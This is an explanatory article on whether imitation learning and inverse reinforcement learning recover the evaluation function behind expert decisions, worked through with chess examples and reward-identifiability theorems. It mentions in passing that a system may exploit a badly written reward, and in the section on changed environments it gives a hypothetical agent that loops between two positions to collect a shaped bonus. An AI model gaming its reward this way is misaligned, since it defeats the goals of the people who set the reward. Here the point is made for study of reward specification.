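# Whether imitation learning recovers the evaluation function behind expert decisions

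## Expert choices, evaluation functions and two ways of learning from them

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task from examples of an expert doing it. The expert may be a chess master, a doctor or a driver, and the examples record what that person chose in each situation. The choices reflect a judgement that some options are better than others, for reasons the expert may not be able to state. A system trained on the choices can become very good at reproducing them without necessarily acquiring the judgement. Much of the research on whether systems acquire it uses board games, where records are plentiful and the quality of a choice is fairly easy to check.

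### One position and its record

In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot (1978) examined one such choice in unusual detail, from a game he had played in April 1936 in the preliminaries of the Dutch championship. He estimated that a chess position allows 30 to 35 legal moves on average; this one allowed many more. He captured a knight in the centre with a bishop (Bxd5 in modern notation) and won soon afterwards. The score of the game records the move but not his reasons for choosing it.

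De Groot later showed 19 players the position and asked each to choose a move while thinking aloud. Four of the five grandmasters whose transcripts he printed also took the knight with the bishop. A database of moves would record their choices identically, but their reasoning differed. Paul Keres calculated a few replies and concluded that White would win. Alexander Alekhine, then world champion, found the move "very strong, that much is certain" and still went through the alternatives. Max Euwe, his predecessor as champion, thought that general considerations could already settle the matter, since one black knight was weak and a black bishop was badly placed. The fifth grandmaster, Salo Flohr, captured a different piece (Nxc6) because he saw nothing decisive and reasoned that a player should then hold on to a small advantage.

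The terms for describing such a choice come from reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn to act for reward. The *position*, or state, is the situation in which the expert must choose. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each choice in each position. If the five grandmasters represented a whole population of players, the population's policy in this position would give Bxd5 a probability of 0.8 and Nxc6 a probability of 0.2. A *reward* is the number assigned to a step or an outcome. In chess, a win might earn 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss nothing.

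The *value* of a position is the total reward a player can expect from there on, given how play continues. With the rewards just listed, a value of 0.8 means the player will score 0.8 of a point on average. The *action value* of a move is the total reward the player can expect after making it. In chess, each move leads to exactly one new position, so a player can compare moves by comparing the positions they produce.

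Nobody can compute these values exactly for an ordinary chess position. Players and programs instead use *search*, looking ahead through possible continuations and scoring the positions they reach with an *evaluation function*. De Groot suggested a simple scale on which a won position counts 10, a favourable one 7 and an even one 5. To prove that a move is best for White, an analyst must show that it guarantees White at least, say, an 8 against every reply, and that Black can hold White to a 6 or less after any other move. The choice depends on both the search and the evaluation function, so two players can choose the same move using different combinations of the two.

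### Copying the choice or inferring the reward

The most direct way to learn from an expert is *behavioural cloning*, which is supervised training to predict the expert's choice from the position. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots and similar systems, gives the usual objective, which is to minimise the average of −log π(a | s), where π is the policy being trained, s is the position and a is the expert's action. On de Groot's position, a model that gives Bxd5 a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11. The loss on this example is the same however the model divides the remaining 0.1 among the other moves, so any information about how those moves rank has to come from other examples.

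*Inverse reinforcement learning* first looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour would be good or optimal, then trains a policy to earn that reward. In the notation of Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, the best policy maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(xₜ, uₜ), where R is the reward for taking action u in state x, t counts the steps, and γ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given R, while the inverse problem is to infer R from the policy or from samples of it. Many different rewards can fit the same behaviour.

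Their example is a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. Behavioural cloning might teach it to turn right at a particular junction, which is no help at a junction the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning might infer that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, a preference the robot can apply on streets it has never seen. The comparison assumes that the method has found the right features, but a reward fitted to a handful of routes could just as well reflect something incidental about them.

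This difference is why the question matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Developers often train on human decisions because a reward is hard to write down and, as Gammelli and colleagues note, a system may exploit a badly written one. But a system trained on decisions may copy good ones without learning what made them good, and such a system will look sound as long as its situations resemble the examples. *Physical AI* cautions that low imitation error does not guarantee success in use, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the system meets.

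McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, point out that a person and a machine may be about equally accurate at a task and still make extremely different decisions when they disagree. Overall scores can hide these differences. They trained a chess network called Maia to predict the move a human will play, whereas an ordinary chess program is designed to find the move that should be played. Even perfect predictions of human moves would not establish why the human plays them.

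Both methods have to work from choices because human experts do not publish numerical evaluations. A chess program's scores can be read directly, and *Expert-Driven Genetic Algorithms for Simulating Evaluation Functions* (2017) describes a way to learn from them. The learner gives random positions to a strong program, records the score for each, and evolves an evaluation function that produces similar scores. A program using the evolved function played as well as the one that supplied the scores. This method cannot be applied to Euwe or Flohr because the records of their games contain only moves.

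### Three things called an evaluation function

"The expert's evaluation function" may mean any of three things, and another of de Groot's transcripts contains all three. De Groot showed Euwe an endgame for ten seconds. Black, to move, had two bishops against a rook and three pawns. Euwe judged Black's material "not too good", then added that the position was not too bad either, because a pair of bishops can often perform miracles. A little later he remarked that he ought to be happy with a draw.

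In one sense, an expert's evaluation function is the reward, meaning the goal the expert is pursuing. Euwe wanted to win, or failing that to draw, and the rules of chess set the value of each result. The reward is known in chess, but the learner in the city-driving example lacks it, and even a doctor may find it hard to spell out the reward behind their own decisions.

The phrase can also mean the result the expert can expect, which for Euwe in this endgame was a draw at best. This is the value of the position under the expert's own policy, and it depends on how well the expert plays the remaining moves. The same endgame is worth less to a weak player who will mishandle the bishops. A player who practises endgames for a year raises this value without changing their goal.

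In the last meaning, the usual one in computer chess, an evaluation function is the set of working criteria with their weights. A simple version is a weighted sum, w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + …, in which each f measures a feature of the position, such as material or king safety, and each w sets how much that feature counts. On the scale that beginners learn (pawn 1, bishop 3, rook 5), Black was two points behind in Euwe's endgame. If "not too bad" was a fair report of his judgement, the pair of bishops and whatever else he noticed must have made up much of the difference. He never gave a weight, and perhaps had none he could have written down.

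Criteria also affect which moves a player considers. In the position from de Groot's own game, three of the five strong Amsterdam club players captured the central knight with a knight and kept the bishop. Although the weaker players shared the grandmasters' goal completely, de Groot thought the main obstacle for most of them was bringing themselves to consider giving up a strong attacking bishop for a knight.

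Different methods target different members of this family. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to infer the goal, a network trained on game results estimates the expected result, and a program that adjusts the weights of hand-written features is meant to find working criteria. Success with one is weak evidence about the others.

### Three tests of recovery

Predicting the expert's move is the most basic test of an imitator. Three further tests, each more demanding than the last, help determine whether it has also recovered the expert's evaluation function.

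The mildest test is whether the system ranks the unchosen options as the expert would. Alekhine and Euwe both played Bxd5, but Alekhine also found the position after Flohr's move, Nxc6, very agreeable, and Euwe kept the move in reserve in case he found nothing better. A system that has learned their judgement should rank Nxc6 near the top, well above an aimless king move. Checking this requires evidence of the expert's ranking beyond the game record, such as a transcript or direct comparisons.

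A harder test is to change the rules or the circumstances and see whether the system's judgement changes as the expert's would. The driver's unfamiliar junction is one such test. Chess offers milder ones. De Groot observes that a player's standing in a tournament generally affects the risks he will take, so a player who needs only a draw may reject a sharp move that he would have played in the same position a week earlier. A system that has only learned to link positions to moves can't reproduce this change. A system that represents the goal separately from the means could in principle lower the value it assigns to winning and work out which move to play.

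The most demanding test is whether the system internally uses the same criteria as the expert. A program could pass the other two tests by calculating far more deeply than any person and considering only wins and losses at the end. Its outputs would agree with Euwe's, but nothing inside it would correspond to a weak knight or a pair of bishops. Researchers cannot tell from outputs alone which criteria a network uses, so they have to examine its internal workings.

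Comparison is also difficult because nobody has a complete account of the human expert's criteria. Flohr found it very hard to put his thoughts into words. Reuben Fine, another of the five grandmasters, later suggested that masters make many rapid calculations that they have no time to report or even remember. The tests are ordered by difficulty, and passing a harder one does not logically guarantee passing an easier one. For example, a program with exactly Euwe's criteria but none of his ability to look ahead would often rank moves differently from him.

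### Measuring strength and agreement

*Elo* ratings measure playing strength from game results. A player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and beating a stronger opponent earns more points than beating a weaker one. A player rated d points higher than their opponent is expected to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available game points, counting a draw as half. A lead of 150 rating points gives an expected score of about 70%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%.

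Ratings measure strength only relative to a pool of opponents. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested one chess network on the website Lichess, where it was rated 2299 against other programs and 2895 against people. A high rating is also weak evidence that a system has recovered the expert's evaluation function, since it may play as well as the expert, or better, using a different one.

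Agreement with the expert needs separate measures. *Move-matching accuracy* is the share of positions in which a model's first choice is the move the person played. *Kendall's tau* compares two whole rankings. It is the number of pairs of options that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and 0 means no overall agreement.

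Suppose Alekhine's remarks imply the ranking Bxd5, Nxc6, Nxd5, Ng4, and a model ranks the same moves Bxd5, Ng4, Nxd5, Nxc6. The model matches his choice, but it orders only three of the six pairs of moves correctly, so Kendall's tau is 0. The gap between move-matching accuracy and tau can widen with more options. A position with 30 legal moves has 435 pairs, and only 29 of them include the move played. A model that ranked that move first and reversed the order of the rest would have perfect move-matching accuracy and a tau of about −0.87.

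Experts seldom rank all 30 moves, so researchers often use the scores of a chess engine, usually Stockfish, as the reference ranking. Stockfish plays far better than any human and can score every legal move in every position, including moves that nobody has ever played. Its scores are in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted them to a winning percentage with the formula 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)), which gives about 59% for an advantage of one pawn and about 75% for three pawns.

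The Stockfish evaluation used as the standard here has human origins. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg describe a version of Stockfish that evaluated positions using rules developed by human experts, and Ruoss and colleagues describe a later version whose network learned from the estimates of an earlier, rule-based version. But the score also depends on a search that no person could carry out, and it estimates the result under much stronger play than the expert's. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that existing engines do not predict human moves well.

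De Groot's position shows how far the two can differ even when they favour the same move. His published analysis proves that Bxd5 wins by force, through deep, hard-to-find variations. Most of the grandmasters who played it stopped calculating well before they had a proof, satisfied that White stood better. A tau computed against an engine therefore measures how closely a model agrees with very strong play, and a model could score highly on it while ranking the moves in an order that neither Euwe nor Flohr would have accepted.

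## What choices alone can reveal about values

Suppose an observer knows the expert's policy exactly. No collection of games is complete enough to reveal it exactly, but the assumption separates two problems. An observer with few games may misjudge how often the expert makes a given choice, and more games will correct that error. The second problem is that some facts about the expert's values can't be recovered even from the whole policy, so more games won't help.

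### An expert who always picks the best option

The simplest expert to model never errs and always makes the same choice in a given position. If Q(s, a) is the action value of choice a in position s, the expert's choice a* satisfies Q(s, a*) ≥ Q(s, a) for every alternative a. The policy contains only these inequalities, so it does not show how much better the expert's choice is or how the alternatives rank among themselves.

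A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities. Every action then has a value of zero, so all behaviour is optimal, including the expert's. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed this out in 2000, in one of the first papers on inverse reinforcement learning. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that any constant reward does the same. They also describe a reward given only when the agent makes the expert's choice, which can fit the expert perfectly but is just the policy in another form.

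Requiring the expert's choice to be strictly better than the alternatives excludes the zero reward but leaves infinitely many others. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives an example in which an agent that moves from A to B may like B or may dislike A. Ng and Russell picked the reward that makes the expert's choices better than the alternatives by the largest margin. This yields a single answer, but the researchers chose the criterion themselves, and nothing in the expert's behaviour supports it.

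### From choice frequencies to differences in value

Real experts vary. A four-to-one split like the one among de Groot's grandmasters can carry information about how close the options are. To use it, the observer needs an assumption about where the variation comes from. The usual one is *softmax choice*, in which better options are chosen more often according to the formula

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ),

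where the sum runs over all the options b in the position and λ is the temperature. At a very low temperature the expert nearly always takes the best option, and at a very high one the choice is close to random.

Researchers justify this formula in two ways. In machine learning, the expert earns the reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. In economics, the expert always takes the best option, but each option's worth includes a random element that the observer cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models give identical probabilities when the random elements follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, so an observer cannot tell the models apart from choices alone. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find it unclear why people should care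 about the entropy of their own policies, which makes the economic model easier to believe when the expert is human.

To see what the frequencies reveal, define the value of the position as V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ). This is a smoothed version of the largest action value, and it includes the entropy bonus. The denominator of the softmax formula is then exp(V(s)/λ), and taking logarithms gives

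log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ.

Now compare two options, a and b, in the same position. V(s) is the same for both, so it cancels:

λ [log π(a | s) − log π(b | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

An expert's choice frequencies determine the differences in value between the options in a position, but not the value of the position itself, V(s). If every option were worth 10 more, V(s) would also rise by 10, and the expert would choose each option as often as before.

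The observer cannot determine the scale of even the differences without knowing the temperature λ, because doubling λ and every reward together leaves the policy unchanged. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) therefore measure rewards in units of the temperature. The same ambiguity arises when programs fit piece values to shogi players' moves.

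If choices in de Groot's position follow a softmax rule, frequencies of 0.8 for Bxd5 and 0.2 for Nxc6 would put the bishop capture ahead by log 4, or about 1.39 temperature units. This figure treats five grandmasters as one variable player, but the split may simply reflect a settled difference of opinion between Flohr and the rest. Softmax also gives every legal move some probability, and five choices are far too few to estimate it for the dozens of moves that none of them chose.

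### Two rewards behind the same behaviour

A small example shows what we can miss without knowing the level. At position X, the expert moves to either Y or Z, and from there chooses between two endings. The endings from Y have rewards of 2 and 0, the endings from Z have rewards of 5 and 3, and the moves from X have zero reward. The temperature is 1 and there is no discounting.

At Y the expert picks the better ending with probability e² / (e² + e⁰), or 88%, and the worse one 12% of the time. The frequencies at Z are the same, because the payoffs of its endings also differ by 2. Yet the value of Y is log(e² + e⁰) = 2.13 and the value of Z is log(e⁵ + e³) = 5.13. (Y's value is above its best payoff because it adds an entropy bonus of 0.37 to the average payoff of 1.76.) Someone who watched the expert only at Y and Z could not tell which was worth more.

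The choice at X seems to supply the missing information. Moving to Z is worth 5.13 and moving to Y is worth 2.13, so the expert picks Z 95% of the time. From the 95%, the observer recovers the gap of 3 between the moves and may conclude that Z is a better position than Y by 3.

But a different reward produces the same behaviour at every position. Suppose the expert receives 3 for moving to Z, and the endings from Z then give only 2 and 0. At Z, the expert still chooses them 88% and 12% of the time. At X, moving to Z is worth 3 + 2.13 = 5.13, so the expert still picks it 95% of the time. Under this reward, Y and Z are equally good positions, and the expert prefers Z only because of the reward for moving there.

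Rawat and Rust describe another reward that always fits, the logarithm of each choice's frequency. With this "copying reward", every position in the example has a value of zero.

| Choice | Expert's frequency | Endings reward | Bonus reward | Copying reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X to Y | 5% | 0 | 0 | −3.05 |
| X to Z | 95% | 0 | 3 | −0.05 |
| Y to its better ending | 88% | 2 | 2 | −0.13 |
| Y to its worse ending | 12% | 0 | 0 | −2.13 |
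| Z to its better ending | 88% | 5 | 2 | −0.13 |
| Z to its worse ending | 12% | 3 | 0 | −2.13 |
| *Value of Y* | | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0 |
| *Value of Z* | | 5.13 | 2.13 | 0 |

An inverse reinforcement learning method that returns only a reward for copying the expert provides no more information than behavioural cloning, because that reward can be constructed from the cloned policy.

### The general result

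The econometricians Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar worked out in 2002 exactly how far this ambiguity extends, and Cao and colleagues proved the corresponding result for reinforcement learning. Fix the dynamics (the probabilities with which each choice leads to each next position) and the discount γ. Two rewards r₁ and r₂ give the same softmax policy if and only if some function Φ of the position satisfies

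r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a) = Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

for every position s and choice a, where s′ is the next position and E is the average over where the choice may lead. The right-hand side is a *reward shaping* term. The theorem therefore means that behaviour in one environment determines the reward up to shaping and no further.

Shaping does not change the policy. Adding the term to the reward raises the immediate payoff of each choice in s by Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]. It also raises the value of each next position by Φ(s′), which contributes γE[Φ(s′)] after discounting. The two expectations cancel, so every option in s gains Φ(s), and equal gains do not affect a softmax choice. The bonus reward in the example comes from setting Φ to −3 at Z and to 0 everywhere else. This subtracts 3 from the reward for both endings from Z and adds 3 to the reward for the step into Z.

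For the other half of the theorem, Cao and colleagues show that an observer can assign any value v(s) to each position and then find exactly one reward,

r(s, a) = v(s) + λ log π(a | s) − γ E[v(s′)],

that yields both those values and the expert's policy. This is bad news for anyone hoping to read an evaluation of positions off a policy, since every possible evaluation is compatible with it. A count gives the same answer. The example has six rewards, one for each choice, but the two frequencies in each position add up to 100% and so supply only one independent number. Three numbers remain free, and they are the values of X, Y and Z.

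Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this limit for continuous positions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also covers continuous choices, and adds that the reward can take any value on events that never occur under the expert's policy.

### When the ambiguity matters

Every reward compatible with the expert's choices leads to the same policy in the environment where the expert acted, so someone who only wants to predict or reproduce the expert's behaviour there can use any of them. The choice of reward matters once the environment changes, and people usually want a reward so that they can use it in a changed environment.

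Suppose someone swaps the two routes out of X, so that the move that used to lead to Z now leads to Y and vice versa. An expert who cares about the endings will switch moves and still reach Z 95% of the time. A system trained on the bonus reward, which assigns the 3 to the old move itself, will keep making that move 95% of the time and end up at Y, even though its policy was identical to the expert's before the swap.

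The result depends on how the observer records the bonus. If the 3 had been a reward for arriving at Z, it would have applied to whichever move led there, and the system would have switched moves as the expert did. Ng and two colleagues showed in 1999 that shaping preserves the best behaviour under any dynamics if it depends on the position reached. A reward that depends only on the current position and the choice includes an average over the old dynamics, which is wrong once the dynamics change.

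A bonus given on arrival can still be unsafe if the rules change. If a new rule allowed a free return from Z to X, a system trained on the bonus reward could go back and forth between them, collecting 3 on each round trip. It would have no reason to do this under the endings reward. The two rewards also lead to different predictions if the expert becomes less patient. If the expert values anything one step away at half its worth, the gap at X under the endings reward is only 1.5, and the expert picks Z 82% of the time. The bonus reward still predicts 95%, because the bonus comes immediately.

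### Knowing some of the payoffs

An observer who already knows part of the reward can often work out the rest. In the example, the observer only needs to know that the moves from X have zero reward and that one ending has a reward of, say, 2. The gap of 3 at X must then come from the endings, and the frequencies determine the other three rewards.

An observer of chess knows the whole reward, including that no move earns anything before the end, so the choices can provide information about the player's beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis in which the researchers assumed that a server earns 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With the reward settled and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they used the direction of serves to infer how the players thought each direction affected their chances of winning. The same reasoning applied to chess would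 aim to infer the result a player expects from a position.

Knowing the final payoff helps less if rewards can also arrive along the way. Cao and colleagues show that the ambiguity remains when the reward may differ from one step to the next. When the reward stays the same at every step, a deadline can resolve the ambiguity, provided the dynamics are varied enough. The expert's last choice depends only on immediate rewards and the known final payoff, while earlier choices depend progressively more on the future, so comparing them separates immediate rewards from future ones. In one example from the paper, state A leads to B or C, B leads back to A, and C leads to B, and seven steps are enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

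Economists usually assume that they know the payoff of one "anchor" action in every position. In John Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine, whose cost was part of the model. The anchor fixes the overall level of the values, which choice frequencies alone don't determine. If an observer knows that the worse ending from Z pays 3, and sees the expert choose it 12% of the time, the value of Z must be 3 − log 0.12, or about 5.1. In chess, resignation is a natural anchor because it always scores 0. If softmax choice held exactly, an observer could calculate the value of every position from how often players resign there, but players resign too rarely in good positions for anyone to measure the frequency.

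Kang calls the anchor assumption "a *normalization*, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are accurate, but they concern different uses. The assumption does not restrict what the model can fit, because some reward will fit the observed behaviour perfectly whatever payoff the observer assigns to the anchor. However, it does affect predictions about a new environment. If the observer in the example assumes that the worse ending always has a payoff of 0, the value of Z comes out as 2.13, and the method returns the bonus reward.

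The same caution applies to other conventions. Hao and colleagues study how to transfer a reward from one environment to another, such as from a test track to city streets. They choose which reward to transfer by fixing its average in each position under some chosen policy. In the example, setting the plain average to zero would give payoffs of 1 and −1 at both Y and Z, which again makes the two positions equal. Their method can estimate this reward efficiently, but the data do not show that it is the expert's.

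### Rewards that depend on position alone

Another approach is to assume that the reward depends only on where the expert is, not on what the expert does there. This seems natural for many goals, but it does not help in the example, because a reward for being at Z and a reward for being at an ending both depend only on position.

An ending shared by Y and Z would help rule out the bonus reward. Suppose the position worth 2 when reached from Y could also be reached from Z. To match the expert's behaviour, the bonus reward would have to assign that position 2 when the expert came from Y and −1 when the expert came from Z. A reward that depends only on position cannot do this.

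Cao and colleagues turn this into a general condition. They call two positions linked if the expert can reach both in one step from the same position, or if a chain of such links connects them. When each choice has only one possible result, or when there are enough different choices, a reward that depends only on position can be identified up to a constant if and only if all the positions are linked. The theorem assumes that the true reward has this form. A driver who dislikes turning left across traffic has a reward that also depends on the action, and a method that considers only position will have to attribute the dislike to the streets.

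### Watching the expert in more than one environment

More informative data can replace some of these assumptions. Suppose the observer sees both the original expert and the impatient one, who counts the next step at half its worth, and knows that both have the same reward. The original expert's 95% implies that the difference in immediate payment at X plus the gap in value between Z and Y equals 3. The impatient expert's 82% implies that the same difference plus half the gap equals 1.5. The gap must therefore be 3 and the difference in immediate payment 0, which rules out the bonus reward. Adding 10 to all four endings would still not change either expert's choices.

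Cao and colleagues prove that observing two experts with the same reward is enough to determine it up to a constant, provided their discounts or dynamics differ in the right way. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a practical test for this in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They combine the two sets of dynamics and discounts into one matrix with two columns for each position. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix's rank (its number of independent columns) is one less than its total number of columns. They confirmed this on a grid of 100 squares where moves went astray twice as often in one environment as in the other, and recovered the true reward up to a constant.

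The environments need to differ enough to distinguish the two rewards in practice. If the impatient expert's discount were 0.99 instead of 0.5, this expert would pick Z 95.1% of the time under one reward and 95.3% under the other. An observer would need roughly 100,000 choices to tell the rewards apart reliably.

An observer cannot recover some features of a reward, however many experts they watch. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment containing a variable that changes independently of the expert's actions and the rest of the state. For example, a driver may prefer sunshine to rain, but their choice of route can't reveal this because it doesn't affect the weather.

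For the same reason, failing to identify the reward fully may do no harm. When Rolland and colleagues added wind that pushed the agent one square in a random direction on their grid, the reward was never fully identifiable. After watching four experts under different distributions of wind, they could still train an optimal policy for a new distribution. They also show that a reward recovered from the observed environments is safe to use in a new one if and only if watching an expert there would not narrow down the reward any further. Otherwise, at least one reward that fits all the observations leads to worse behaviour there.

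*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing the environments in which to collect demonstrations. A robotics laboratory can easily change the weight of an object, whereas every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. The method first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one expected to add most to what the learner knows about the reward. It needed as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods did to learn rewards that transferred equally well. Its guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert follows softmax choice at a known temperature. If the expert errs in some other way, the possible loss grows with the size of the error.

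A chess player's record contains little variation of this kind because the rules never change. Tournament standings and time limits vary the circumstances somewhat, but the theorems require the reward to stay the same, and a player who needs only a draw has a different reward for that game.

### Preferring simple rewards

When none of this is available, researchers can choose among the compatible rewards by preferring simple ones. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that may change over time and look for the one that changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, extending each stretch of constant reward as long as a single reward can explain the expert's choices. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes.

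Restricting the reward to a few known features is another form of simplicity, and it can remove the ambiguity completely if the features are right. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a model of a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity rises and falls on its own. The reward was not identifiable without restrictions, but once they required it to be a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, they recovered all three weights exactly.

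The firm's true reward was such a sum because the researchers built it that way. With a human expert, nobody can check the list of features against the truth, and a simple reward may fit only because the observer has left out something the expert cares about. Belomestny and colleagues select a reward by a least-squares rule, and they state that the rule picks one representative without removing the ambiguity. Simplicity also may not produce a single answer. In the example, the endings reward and the bonus reward each have three non-zero payments, so a preference for the fewest cannot decide between them.

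## What copying expert moves teaches about the value of positions

The limits described above hold even for an observer who knows the expert's policy exactly. Behavioural cloning only estimates that policy from a finite record, which contains only one move for most positions. Cloned networks still choose sensible moves in positions that nobody has played, so they must have learned something about what makes a move good. Experiments, mostly in chess, give some idea of how much they learn.

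### The procedure step by step

The cloned chess network of Ruoss and colleagues is a typical example. It takes in the position as 77 characters, which encode the contents of the squares, the side to move, the castling rights and a few counters. It outputs a score for each of the 1,968 moves the notation can express, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The target is the expert's move a, and the loss is −log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability the network assigns to that move in position s. Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to lower the average loss over millions of positions. During play, a program picks the most probable legal move.

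For a single example, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − π(a | s) as the score of the expert's move a rises, and it grows at a rate of π(b | s) as the score of any other move b rises. A training step therefore pushes the expert's move up and pushes every other move down in proportion to its current probability. Suppose a network looking at de Groot's position gives Bxd5 a probability of 50%, and gives 5% each to Nxc6, which a grandmaster chose, and to a move that loses the queen. Training on a record of Bxd5 pushes the other two down equally. The loss does not depend on the result of the game, on how much worse the alternatives were, or on their order.

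After training on thousands of games in which players keep their queens, the network will give moves that blunder the queen a low probability in almost every position. But training lowers a bad move's probability less as that probability shrinks. If two bad moves have probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.00001, swapping those probabilities barely changes the loss, so training has little effect on which move ranks higher.

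What a network learns depends closely on its labels, as a side experiment by Ruoss and colleagues illustrates. When they let the cloned network choose from all 1,968 moves, it picked a legal one in 99.5% of test positions. A network trained on the values of legal moves did so in only 0.5%, because its training data included no illegal moves.

Cloning has mathematical guarantees about performance. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) study a setting where the learner never sees a reward and the expert need not be optimal. They prove that if the expert always makes the same choice in a given position, the reward lost by cloning with the log loss is at most of the order of R log|Π| / n, where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recorded games. The length of the game does not appear in this bound,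 provided that the same parameters are used at every step and the expert's policy is among the candidates. This eases an old worry that a small error takes the learner into a position the expert never reached, where it errs again, so that losses pile up over a long task.

The bound holds for any reward on the same scale, whatever the expert was trying to achieve, so it is useful to someone who cannot write the reward down. For the same reason, it gives no information about what the reward is.

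### The same network with three kinds of label

Ruoss and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison of cloning and value learning, using ChessBench, a dataset they built from 10 million Lichess games. They had Stockfish 16 score positions and moves, with 50 milliseconds per score, and trained the same 9-million-parameter network on three kinds of label. One version learned the value of each legal move, another learned the value of each position, and the cloned version learned only which move Stockfish scored highest.

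The versions also choose their moves differently. The action-value network scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. The position-value network scores the position after each legal move and plays the move that leads to the worst position for the opponent. The clone plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability.

| Label | Puzzles solved | Best move found | Kendall's tau | Relative Elo with equal data |
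|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 83.3% | 63.0% | 0.259 | +252 |
| Position values | 77.5% | 58.5% | 0.215 | +264 |
| Best move only | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0.116 | 0 |

The clone finds Stockfish's best move almost as often as the position-value network does, but its agreement with Stockfish's full ranking of moves is only about half as high, with a Kendall's tau of 0.116 compared with 0.215. Ignoring ties, this means the clone puts about 56% of pairs of moves in the right order and the position-value network about 61%, where guessing would give 50%. Even the action-value network orders only 63% correctly, perhaps because many moves in a typical position are almost equally good or equally bad. The clone also falls well behind the position-value network on puzzles, where one wrong move anywhere in the solution counts as a failure.

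The action-value network had an advantage in the first three columns of results because it trained on about 30 times as much data, with every position supplying one example for each legal move. Ruoss and colleagues therefore retrained all three versions on 40 million examples each and had them play one another. The action-value network then led the position-value network only in tau. The clone remained about 250 Elo behind both, which corresponds to an expected score of about 19% against either.

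Their main explanation is that the clone's labels record only which move Stockfish scored highest. They suspect that training on a full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, but they did not test this. The explanation agrees with the theory, since an expert who always picks the best option reveals only that this option is better than the others.

Some of the 250 points may also come from the extra computation the value networks use to choose a move. In a position with 30 legal moves, each value network runs 30 times, while the clone runs once. The position-value network in effect looks one move ahead. The experiment does not separate the effect of this extra computation from the effect of the labels.

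The expert here is also an engine, so the result may not apply directly to people. When Stockfish scored several moves as equal, the researchers arbitrarily kept one. Human players choose different moves in the same position, so a large collection of their games contains some of the information about close alternatives that the ChessBench labels lack, along with the players' mistakes.

### Labels that cover more than one move

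The closest evidence on fuller labels comes from AlphaZero and its open-source counterpart, Leela Chess Zero. These programs learn by playing themselves, using a search that examines promising moves more often than others. Their networks learn to predict each move's share of the search, so a single label can spread over several moves. A second output, the value head, predicts the result of the game. Researchers can therefore make the same network play either its most probable move or the move that leads to the best predicted result.

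In every such comparison, the network performed better when it chose moves by value. Ruoss and colleagues measured AlphaZero's network at 1777 Elo when it chose by probability and 1992 when it chose by value, and a Leela network at 2292 and 2418, respectively. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 2374 and 2466 for a newer Leela network, which solved 93.5% of puzzles by probability and 97.2% by value. An older Leela network in the same tournament scored 2096 and 2168.

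In three of these four networks, the gap is at most about half the size of the one in ChessBench. This is weak evidence that fuller labels help, because the value heads learned from game results instead of Stockfish's scores, and Monroe and colleagues estimate that choosing by value takes about 20 times as much computation per move. Ratings and puzzle scores are also poor measures of how well a network ranks the moves it rejects.

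A move's share of the search can differ from its value, because the search may visit a move often either when its continuations look good or when the network rated it highly to begin with. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) call these shares a noisy proxy for the move most likely to win when the network plays without search. The released Leela network they studied solved 93.9% of 100,000 puzzles, and in 71% of its failures the solution was its second choice. A network trained to match these shares evidently learns a good deal about the order of the leading moves, even where its first choice is wrong.

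Miłosz and colleagues then trained the network further through self-play without search, using the game result as the reward. Its puzzle accuracy rose to 94.9%. The gains came from moving solutions that the network had already ranked second or third into first place, and none came from solutions it had given a probability below about 5%.

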